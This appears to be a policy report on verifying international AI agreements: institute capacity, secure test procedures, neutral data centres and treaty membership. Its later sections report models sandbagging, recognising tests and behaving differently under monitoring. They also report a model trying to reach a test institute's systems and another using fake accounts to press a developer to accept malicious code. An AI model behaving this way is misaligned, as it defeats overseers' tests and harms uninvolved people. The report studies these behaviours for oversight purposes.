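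One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39. A single attempt at each puzzle would therefore have been a poor measure of either model's ability. The uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts, so ten were hardly better. The models also hit faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the puzzles they failed, which means the scores may understate their ability. A Verifier would have to rule out such faults before treating a low score as reassuring.

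### Where the United States was missing

The United States helped lead the pilot but is missing from the published lists of participants in the multilingual and agent exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, and Vij and colleagues list the same participants for the multilingual exercise. Adan and colleagues, however, treat the United States as absent only from the agent exercise. The February 2025 round also included a cybersecurity strand, which may explain the difference.

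UK AISI's summary of the agent exercise gives no reason for the American absence. The exercise came out a month after the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave it new priorities. The timing makes a change of policy a plausible explanation but does not prove it.

The United States has not left the Network, and American methods remain important to its work. The cybersecurity strand used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared. The best-practice document of July 2026 builds on guidance from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the members' points of agreement. But the United States, which has most of the leading developers, took no recorded part in the Network's largest exercise, and a verification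 regime could hardly allow such an absence.

### How much capacity the members share

The exercises produced common methods and let small institutes contribute things that large ones lacked. Kenya supplied ten fraud tasks, the tools for them, and expertise in Kiswahili. Australia drew on five outside organisations, including a national research agency and a university institute. Singapore published the multilingual prompts and its testing software, so another institute could take over if Singapore withdrew. The new institute would need time to match Singapore's experience.

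Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Both may have chosen their roles, and dividing the work is efficient, but an institute that only translates prompts and marks answers has not shown that it could repeat a test by itself. A regime that wanted several independent results on a disputed model could not assume that all ten members would provide one.

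The language coverage also has gaps. The institutes tested Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member. Adan and colleagues point out that the automatic judges were least reliable in the languages whose speakers had the least control over the judging tools, but do not claim that one caused the other.

None of the Network's exercises tested the hardest part of verification, getting access to a model that its developer has not released. The first two used models that anyone could download. The agent exercise added at least one closed model, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, but the reports do not describe any model as unreleased. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but they did so with the companies' consent and outside the Network's exercises.

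### What the Network lacks

The Network's members share methods and sometimes share work, but any legal powers belong to national governments or the EU. The Network itself has no right of access to models and cannot order a developer to answer questions, hand over records or delay a release. It also has no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether a state has broken an agreement.

The Network's experience is also relevant to only one of the four tasks, checking the properties of a declared model. For Daley's agreement as written, the Network would therefore be useful mainly as a source of trained people.

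Even if the Parties added a rule limiting models' capabilities, no single small member would be essential. British testers could replace Australian ones in most technical work, and a regime could hire speakers of many languages elsewhere. Access to unreleased models would be harder to replace, because if the United States did not require its developers to provide them, the other nine members could test only what the companies chose to show them.

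### Budgets, staff and legal powers

The institutes differ greatly in size, and governments report the institutes' resources in ways that are hard to compare. Several figures below date from an institute's launch.

| Institute | Money and staff | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Part of a government department, set up without its own statute | By agreement with developers |
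| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Part of NIST | By agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, not all of them testers | The EU's AI Act | Can demand access to models covered by the Act |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, announced in 2024 | Government programme | By agreement |
| South Korea | At least 30 staff planned at launch in 2024 | A national AI law in force since January 2026 | By agreement |
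| Australia | 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years | Government programme | By agreement |

The AI Office is the exception in the last column. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, if necessary with access to their source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a developer could avoid them by not offering its most advanced model there. The Act's confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission may share.

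An institute can be limited by computing capacity as well as by money. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing capacity of its own. It could design a test for a regime and still depend on another member to run it.

### China's counterpart

China is not a member of the network and took no part in the three exercises. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its international debut during an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The association brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Some of these organisations test models, but the association itself works mainly as a point of contact for foreigners and has no known power over Chinese developers.

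The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip, does have such power. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content and does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Still, a regime that needed to compel a Chinese developer to submit a model would need the regulator as well as the association.

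China and the Network's members are in contact largely through researchers. In April 2025, Chinese, American and other scientists met in Singapore and drew up a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. A second edition followed in 2026. Such meetings help researchers get to know each other and develop a common vocabulary, but they do not give either side experience of running a test together and arguing over the result, as the three institutes did in the pilot.

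China's absence affects the two sides differently. Chinese companies have released many of their best models for download, so foreign institutes can test them without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. For released models, Chinese testers would therefore depend more on American cooperation than American testers would on Chinese cooperation, but testing each other's unreleased models would require cooperation from both sides.

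### Giving the institutes verification work

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 on managing the risks of AI that automates AI research. The last is that countries with national AI institutes should work together on verification techniques and on guidelines for those risks. Members of the Network would work with countries outside it that have similar bodies, such as China. IFP wants to involve more than the United States and China because other countries will eventually build powerful models, and because American and Chinese developers already use a lot of compute in third countries.

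IFP wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry that would build hardware testbeds, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants to place CAISI staff inside AI companies. For this work, IFP proposes at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, which is close to what the United Kingdom already spends on its institute.

This plan would fill a gap, because the Network's members have practised testing models but have not jointly tested a network tap or a power sensor. The institutes already employ people who understand large models, and they have learned to trace a disagreement to its source. Engineers could use the same habits when checking monitoring equipment together.

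It is less certain that China would trust the results. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement might make other governments less confident in the technology. It would ideally include them in the research, or at least let them see it, but gives priority to speed. IFP's report also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, and that CAISI advise on export controls and help stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to see CAISI as a competitor's agency. Cooperation might still be possible if Chinese engineers could examine the equipment themselves.

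Developers could object that if the institutes took on a compliance role, they could lose the voluntary cooperation on which most of them depend. A company that lets UK AISI test a model before release can learn about a weakness in time to fix it. If the same finding could lead to an accusation against the company's home state, its lawyers would probably advise it to show the institute less and to do so later. The institute might then know less about new models than it does now. A foreign institute would be especially vulnerable because a developer could stop inviting it.

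Aviation offers a partial answer. When the American aviation regulator began collecting confidential reports of near misses in 1975, pilots worried that it would use the reports to punish them. NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. A government could likewise separate the team that helps developers find faults from the team that checks compliance, and limit what the first team may tell the second. The law would have to require this separation, since a developer would have little reason to rely on a promise between two offices of the same institute.

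An institute that relies on voluntary access may hesitate to publish damaging results about a company's current model, because it needs the company's goodwill to see the next one. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure among researchers who rely on companies' infrastructure. A legal right of access would remove some of that pressure. The European AI Office will be the first real test of whether developers remain candid with a body that can fine them, but its powers are too new to provide much evidence yet.

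The objection is also weaker against what IFP proposes. An institute can design a sensor, attack a prototype or agree on how to repeat a test without accusing anybody. The members could do that work now and leave the decision about who enforces an agreement until one exists. Developers would have more reason to worry if an institute began to use the equipment on their data centres, but a government would first have to give it the right to enter.

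## What a state needs before it relies on another's test result

Suppose the United States and China add a safety test to Daley's agreement. The United States then tells China that an unreleased American model scored 17% on the agreed test of weapons knowledge, below the agreed danger level of 20%. An American company ran the test on its own computers, and Chinese officials have never seen the model. They would have little reason to believe the score, even if it were true.

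Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in relying on such a test: making sure testers examine the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having a test that works. A rival would also want evidence that the company ran the whole agreed test and didn't report only the most favorable of several attempts. No single participant can provide all four assurances.

| What must hold | Who supplies the assurance | What weakens it |
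|---|---|---|
| The model tested is the model in use | Developer, with the model and its deployment records; host state, with access to the servers; chip vendor, with attestation | Frequent updates; copies at undeclared sites |
| Testers ran the agreed test in full | Institutes from both sides, which approve the code; chip vendor, whose chips sign a record of what ran | Flaws in the chips' security |
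| Neither side learned the other's secrets | Chip vendor; host state of the test facility; guards from both sides | Physical access to the machines; too many results |
| The test measures the danger | Institutes and outside scientists; developer, with deeper access | Models that recognise tests or underperform in them |

### From the weights to an agreed answer

The procedure below combines proposals by Scher and Thiergart and by Harack and colleagues, and adds some detail. No rival states have used anything like it.

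The developer first computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, or parameters. A standard formula turns the whole file into a short string, usually 256 bits (32 bytes) long, even for a 2-terabyte model. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. By giving the fingerprint to both governments before the test, the developer commits to one exact model without revealing anything about it.

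The developer should also commit to the software that runs the model, the model's standing instructions, the tools it can use and the amount of reasoning it can do. The Network's pilot showed that the same model can score quite differently when testers prompt it differently.

Engineers from both sides then approve the test software. The Americans look for anything that could copy the weights or send out more than the agreed result. The Chinese check the scoring and make sure that the test is thorough enough to reveal what the model can do.

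They also have to agree on a margin for chance. If the test has 1,000 questions, a score of 17% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so Beijing could be 95% confident that the model's true score was below 19%. With only 200 questions, the true score could be as high as just over 21%, so the model should not pass.

The test runs under confidential computing, which stops the machine's operator from reading the data. Before the developer releases the key to its encrypted weights, it requests attestation from the chips that only the approved code is present. The Verifier does the same before releasing its questions. The approved code then computes a fingerprint of the weights it receives and compares that fingerprint with the developer's commitment. Fingerprinting a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes.

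Only the agreed result leaves the machine, signed together with the fingerprints of the model and the test. A pass or fail carries one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7. Twenty yes-or-no results could distinguish about a million possibilities, so a Verifier that kept choosing new tests could learn a lot about a model without seeing its weights. The Parties therefore need to limit both the number of results that leave and the detail in each.

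Months after the test, inspectors have to confirm that the model serving customers is the one that passed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the deployed model under confidential computing too, so that its servers can attest to the weights they have loaded. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of servers. The example site's 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, and if 5% of those ran a different model, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also use the committed weights to recompute a sample of the answers that customers received.

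The last step, confirming that the thing inspected is the thing in use, is easy to neglect. Britain has a centre that examines the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Harack and colleagues cite it as a precedent for controlled access to secrets. The examiners had good access, but for years the centre's oversight board warned that it could not confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

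An exact fingerprint also stops matching whenever the developer changes the model, and developers often do, for example by compressing it to make it cheaper to run. Repeating the full test after every small fix would be slow, but even a little extra training can change a model's abilities. The Parties could require a fingerprint and a short automatic test for every version, and a full test after any large change.

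Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that minimal versions of these techniques would soon be available, but warned that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The procedure also covers only declared models.

### Questions that both sides want to keep secret

Harack and colleagues recommend building the testing equipment and software as openly as possible, while keeping at least some of the test questions secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to give reassuring answers. Some questions would also be dangerous to share, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

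But the developer has its own reasons to fear secret questions. A Verifier could use them to find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, for instance, and so discover a weakness in the other side's forces. The developer's government would want some assurance that questions it cannot read are not being used this way.

Harack and colleagues offer several partial answers. Examiners from neutral states could read the questions. The Verifier could commit to a fingerprint of its questions before learning what checks the other side would run on them, so including anything improper would be risky. The tested side could refuse a test, but refusing one that neutral examiners considered harmless would look like an admission. Harack and colleagues leave the problem open because each check on the questions may itself need checking.

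Two governments could use three sets of test questions, one public and one kept secret by each government. If a model scored much better or much worse on the public set than on a secret one, the institutes would know which results to investigate.

### A data centre that neither side controls alone

Neither side would want the test to run in the other's territory. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to a machine can defeat any protection built into it. In their plan, the test would therefore run in a mutually verified data centre, which both sides would inspect from construction onwards and then monitor continuously. A neutral state or an international institution would operate the centre.

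Both sides would help guard the building, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Guards cannot stop the host state from seizing the building by force, so each side might reserve the right to erase or destroy every device that holds data. That would protect the secrets, but it would also let either government halt testing at any time. Having several centres in different countries would make a halt less damaging and stop any one host from threatening to close its centre to win concessions.

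Harack and colleagues think a neutral state may be one of the best overall locations for the site. It would mainly contribute territory where neither rival has police powers. It would also control who and what crosses the border to reach the site, protect the outer perimeter, supply power and give the staff legal protection. It could also provide examiners for disputed questions. It would not see the models or the questions, and Harack and colleagues expect hosting to bring it little or no diplomatic or military power.

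The host would not need an AI industry. Suppose a model attempts each of a test's 1,000 questions ten times and produces 20,000 tokens per attempt. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the whole test would take 4 × 10^20. At 10% utilisation, 64 H100s would finish in about 18 hours. They would fit in eight ordinary servers, draw about 90 kilowatts and cost around $2 million at 2025 prices. Tests that involve retraining the model would need more computing power, but guarding the site would probably still cost more than equipping it.

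Security is the main obstacle to building the centre. Harack and colleagues believe that construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need to be built. Cutting the centre off from outside networks would protect its secrets but make it harder for the two governments to monitor it remotely.

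The centre must contain the model it is testing as well as keep out spies. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. In a separate incident, agents with internet access acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control over internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most testing by October. If an experienced institute had to do this, the Parties should expect to spend time proving that a new centre's containment works before they bring in a frontier model.

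Containment limits the test itself. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme cannot verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet. Testers would therefore have to give an AI agent a simulated internet, which makes it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

### One yes or no from a human assessor

Automatic tests sometimes give unclear results, and software might miss something that an expert would notice. Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could then examine parts of the model, its training records or its answers inside the mutually verified data centre. The developer's side would approve each item the assessor saw. For each judgment, the assessor would send both governments a single bit indicating whether the material complied.

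They don't settle on a way to send the bit. One suggestion is a flag visible from far outside the building, because a flag can carry little hidden information.

Operators can't wipe a human assessor's memory after an assessment, as they can a computer's. Harack and colleagues therefore consider banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, an assessor might have to live in an isolated place for years, but Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable except perhaps in a crisis that threatened the whole agreement. They also doubt that a person could add much to what software finds in terabytes of weights or training data. Assessors would be more useful for shorter material, such as the plan for how a model will operate.

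A one-bit answer, yes or no, protects secrets well, but outsiders cannot examine the reasoning behind it. A government that disliked the answer could call the assessor biased or incompetent. Three assessors, one trusted by each side and one from a neutral country, would be harder to dismiss. Reporting only the number of yes votes would still release at most two bits.

### When the model recognises the test

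If all this worked, Beijing would have a genuine score from the right model, but it still would not know whether the score reflected the danger. Harack and colleagues treat any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users often keep discovering new ones for months after its release. Baker and colleagues add that even a verified score below the limit does not show that the rule addresses the danger the Parties care about.

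Secure hardware cannot help if the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use. The model may score below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear to meet a limit on dangerous knowledge that it exceeds. It may also recognise the test and behave better than usual, which would hide violations of a rule about how it must behave.

A year ago the evidence of sandbagging was fairly mild. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of findings by UK AISI, reports that models could sometimes underperform when testers prompted them to, but there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game in which one team built models that underperformed and another tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably distinguish the underperforming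 models from ordinary ones. Briefly training the models on correct answers was the most promising way to bring out their full ability, although it sometimes improved ordinary models too.

Evidence that models recognise tests has since grown much stronger. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes one pre-release test in which, in 96% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

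A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked for cases where recognition did make a difference, using tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. A foreign government would need that information to interpret a passing score.

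A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If an agreement had set its limit at 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed or failed depending on that one line. The work took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and the author calls the result tentative.

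OpenAI's researchers, however, found that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling a model it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions. A Verifier therefore cannot adjust every score by a fixed amount to account for test recognition, because the error can go either way.

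Two organisations that know the same models well can still disagree about what a test result means. During a British test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Anthropic and UK AISI both later found that newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The United States and China would have the same disagreement, with much less goodwill between them.

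The same doubt would apply to test results for Chinese models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the laboratory Neo Research found test recognition in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Neither government could therefore treat the problem as a fault of the other's developers, which may make it easier for them to study it together.

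A bad result remains informative even when a model recognises the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. An agreement should likewise treat a fail as strong evidence and a pass as weaker evidence that needs support from other sources.

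### Deeper access and repeated tests

Some of that support can come only from the developer. A tester who can only send questions to a model sees little more than a customer does. With access to the weights, institutes could train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. With records of ordinary use, they could make the kind of comparison Hsu and Arnesen made. The records would contain customers' data, so the analysis would have to run in the mutually verified data centre or under similar protection.

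Harack and colleagues propose another check that needs the developer's training code. Testers could use the code to train several small models on known data, measure how ability grows with size, and estimate how well the full model should perform. A score far below the estimate would be a warning. But the code is probably the developer's most valuable secret, so the Parties might reserve this check for models close to the limit.

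Testers also learn a lot from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this text, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep it readable. But UK AISI's December findings show that some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing out the steps, which makes the text a less dependable source. IAPS also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used models to help debug the systems that tested them. Under an agreement, someone other than the model's developer should check the test software, without relying on the model under test.

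Repeating the test at several institutes helps only if their tests differ. If two independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 4%, and with three it falls below 1%. If the model recognises all of them for the same reason, the chance stays close to 20% however many institutes test it. The Network's common methods make scores easier to compare, but they could also lead every member to miss the same ability. An institute trusted by each side, and preferably one from a third country, should therefore write its own secret tests as well as running the shared one.

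If the developer of an unreleased model refuses access, its government has to order the developer to cooperate, or the Parties have to treat the model as having failed. Harack and colleagues also mention a fallback that would not depend on tests. The Parties could cap the size of models below the smallest that might plausibly be dangerous, but this would also forbid many harmless ones.

The chip vendor is easier to replace in the test centre than in ordinary data centres, because the Parties can choose which hardware to install there. They have less choice if a model runs only on its developer's own chips, as a Google model built for TPUs might. Google would then have to supply the chips or adapt the model to run on other chips. If it adapted the model, the institutes would have to show that the new version was as capable as the original.

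## Whether the United States and China are enough

The United States and China together host about 82% of the world's AI compute, and nearly all the leading developers answer to one government or the other. If both signed an agreement like Daley's, they would still have to decide how many other states to bring in, and how soon. Some proposals start with the two powers, in the expectation that others will follow. A larger starting group could include the other main compute hosts and chip suppliers. The UN's leadership wants every country to have a say.

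### Two powers, a limited group or nearly everyone

Scher and colleagues aim for global membership in their MIRI draft treaty but would start with the United States and China. They consider the two countries essential because most frontier development happens there, and they expect a coalition of the two to attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones. The agreement could also adapt quickly if only a few governments had to approve changes. Their plan would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and move in stages to a full ban.

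Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, also begins with a deal between the United States and China. In it, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier before anyone builds superintelligence. The MIRI draft would instead stop everyone roughly where they are. Countries such as France or India would therefore have more to gain from Plan A, while the United States would give up more of its lead.

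American organisations wrote both of those plans. In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe, are more cautious. They examine what the two powers could verify together and want research on methods that both would trust, but they do not propose a treaty. They speak for themselves, not their governments, but their paper shows that interest in American–Chinese verification extends beyond American think tanks.

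The case for a larger starting group is practical. Daley expects a real regime to need the states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training capacity, but he doesn't say which states should join. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group is a useful precedent for starting small. Seven governments founded it in the mid-1970s, and it now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues on grounds of fairness that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes the two UN bodies through which he wants countries to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and the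 Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence.

How many members an agreement needs depends partly on its purpose. Under Daley's agreement, third countries matter mainly as places where American or Chinese companies could hide a training run. If a French developer caught up, it would be a new competitor, but the two powers could still exchange warnings and keep building. Under a halt, the same developer would eventually overtake both powers. An agreement that set a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would need nearly universal membership, because almost any country could exceed it.

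### How soon others would catch up

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They drew on country comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They said it was unclear how far the most advanced models were from superintelligence.

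The six-month figure is about a year old, and the gap may have changed since. Public test scores are an imperfect measure of the current gap because they leave out models that American laboratories have not released.

The gap is not quite the same as the time a pause would buy, because the follower may move at a different speed once the leader stops. In simplified form,

T = g × v/w

where T is the time the follower needs to catch up, g is the gap in months of the leader's past progress, v is the leader's speed during those months, and w is the follower's speed. With a six-month gap and equal speeds, catching up takes six months. A follower half as fast needs a year. Chinese developers might well slow down if they depend partly on training their models on the outputs of American ones, because those would stop improving. But if the gap has shrunk to three months, even a follower at half speed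 would need only six.

Downloadable models may have shortened the couple of years that everyone else would need to catch up. A developer in France or the UAE can start with a model released by a Chinese company instead of training one from scratch. A later halt could stop new releases but not recall copies people already had.

Going beyond the frontier would take skilled researchers, good data and a lot of compute. Countries other than the United States and China have around 3 million H100-equivalents. A developer with 150,000 of these, a twentieth of the total, could reach 10^27 FLOP in 195 days. But American companies own many of those chips, and Washington could order them not to rent the chips out for such a run. Two years may be too long an estimate for reaching today's public frontier, but it still seems reasonable for getting well beyond it.

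If this is right, the United States and China could begin a halt by themselves but would have perhaps a year or two to bring in any other country with a capable developer and enough chips. Daley's agreement would allow more time to recruit competitors, but the main countries that host chips would have to join almost immediately, because an American or Chinese company could rent chips abroad as soon as monitoring began at home.

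### Why the leader would accept monitoring

A large lead in AI might bring lasting dominance. If so, Daley argues, warning the rival would weaken the leader's advantage. The trailing country would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

A simple comparison shows how strong this objection is. Let q be the amount by which secrecy raises the leader's chance of lasting dominance, V the value it places on dominance, and W what it would gain from being able to see its rival's large runs. The leader does better to refuse if

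qV > W

Suppose V is 100 and W is 5. The leader should then refuse monitoring if secrecy raises its chance of dominance by more than five percentage points. A government that values dominance highly enough may therefore refuse even if it thinks dominance unlikely.

Daley answers that both sides may be unsure whether a temporary lead will last. Warning is then worth having if it spares both countries an emergency mobilisation that would do them more harm than secrecy could do them good. A lead of only a few months gives this view some support, but it might matter more if AI were already speeding up research, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

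Another reply is that the winner of a race might lose control of what it built. Scher and colleagues admit that their MIRI draft agreement would give up America's lead, but they accept this because they think racing is more dangerous. Suppose a halt removed a 10% chance of a catastrophe that the leader valued at −100. The halt would then be worth 10 more to it, and secrecy would have to add over 15 percentage points to the leader's chance of dominance instead of five. This reply supports the MIRI draft more than Daley's agreement, under which the race continues in the open. It would also persuade only a government that believes in the danger, and Scher and colleagues say that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

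On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo. Their request suggests that industry might oppose monitoring less than expected. Still, executives do not decide national strategy, and a company that is behind has reasons of its own to want the others to slow down.

The United States may also have something to learn from China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that America's lead in safety tests and safeguards is far from guaranteed and that both countries would benefit from sharing them. It points to China's four years of experience with mandatory registration and testing of models. Sharing would help both countries, but they could share tests without opening their data centres.

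In 1922 Britain, long the world's leading naval power, agreed to parity with the United States in battleships, largely because the United States could afford to outbuild it. The American share of new AI compute is rising, so the United States has less reason than Britain had to trade away its lead before losing it.

The commentary *America First* considers whether the United States could slow AI progress without a deal, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. With a lead of a few months, the United States could pause for a few weeks without much risk of losing first place, but a longer pause would be harder to sustain.

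An agreement would have to cover more than training runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), which proposes audited reports on how companies use compute, warns that if companies delayed training but kept improving their algorithms, they would build up a stock of unused progress. China could steal it, or the companies could use it all at once when training resumed. In September, Guterres said that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

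### A group without China, or without the United States

If China stayed out, the United States, the chip suppliers and the main hosts could still check a great deal by opening their data centres to one another, counting the chips that Taiwan packages and tracing resales. But about 10% of the world's compute, or roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would remain in China. Those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days. Satellites could find the largest Chinese sites, and testers could examine the models that Chinese companies release, but neither method would reliably detect a large training run before it finished.

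Such a group could therefore verify its members' promises to one another, but could not assure them that their main rival was showing the same restraint. That might be enough for a commitment to test models before release, but not for a strict limit on training, which American politicians would see as giving China an advantage. The group might also make it harder for China to join later. If the same governments ran both the inspections and the export controls, Beijing would have good reason to see the regime as a way of containing China.

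A group without the United States would be much weaker. China and all other countries together host about 28% of the world's compute. Host states could admit inspectors to American-owned data centres on their territory, but the companies might refuse to explain what their customers were running. The group would have no access to the 12.3 million H100-equivalents in the United States, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in under two and a half days.

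A regime without the United States would probably lose Nvidia's help with attestation, and Taiwan would be reluctant to send chip records to a body that included China but not the United States. The EU could use its law to demand access to American models on the European market, but not to models that companies kept for use in the United States. China would expose its own data centres without learning much about American ones.

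The amount of compute left unchecked would differ greatly depending on whether the United States or China stayed out, but the absence of either would rule out a limit on training that both could trust. Other countries could meanwhile develop sensors, train inspectors and agree on tests. They would be wise to use equipment that both American and Chinese engineers could later examine.

### The risk of naming indispensable members

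A treaty that cannot take effect until every indispensable state has ratified it may never take effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, although nearly 180 states have ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. During the negotiations, India objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on its consent even though it had already refused to join. The treaty's monitoring stations are operating, but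 on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

A long list of states that must all ratify makes failure likely even when most governments are willing. If each of 44 states had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.98^44, or about 41%. With two states it would be about 96%. In practice the decisions are not independent, and this can lower the odds further because one government may wait for another. Each named state also gains a veto that it can trade for concessions on unrelated matters.

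| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 listed states | 1996 | Not yet |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 1993 | 1997 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 2017 | 2021 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
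| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances | 11 states with at least two-thirds of world consumption | 1987 | 1989 |

Requiring only a set number of ratifications gets a treaty started and can put pressure on reluctant governments. The 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in October 1996, fixed the date it would take effect. The United States and China ratified four days before that date. Late members would have missed the chance to shape the new organisation, and American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out.

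Requiring a minimum number of ratifications does not guarantee that the right states join. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect without any nuclear-armed members. Fifty countries with hardly any AI chips could bring an AI agreement into force in the same way, leaving its inspectors with almost nothing to inspect.

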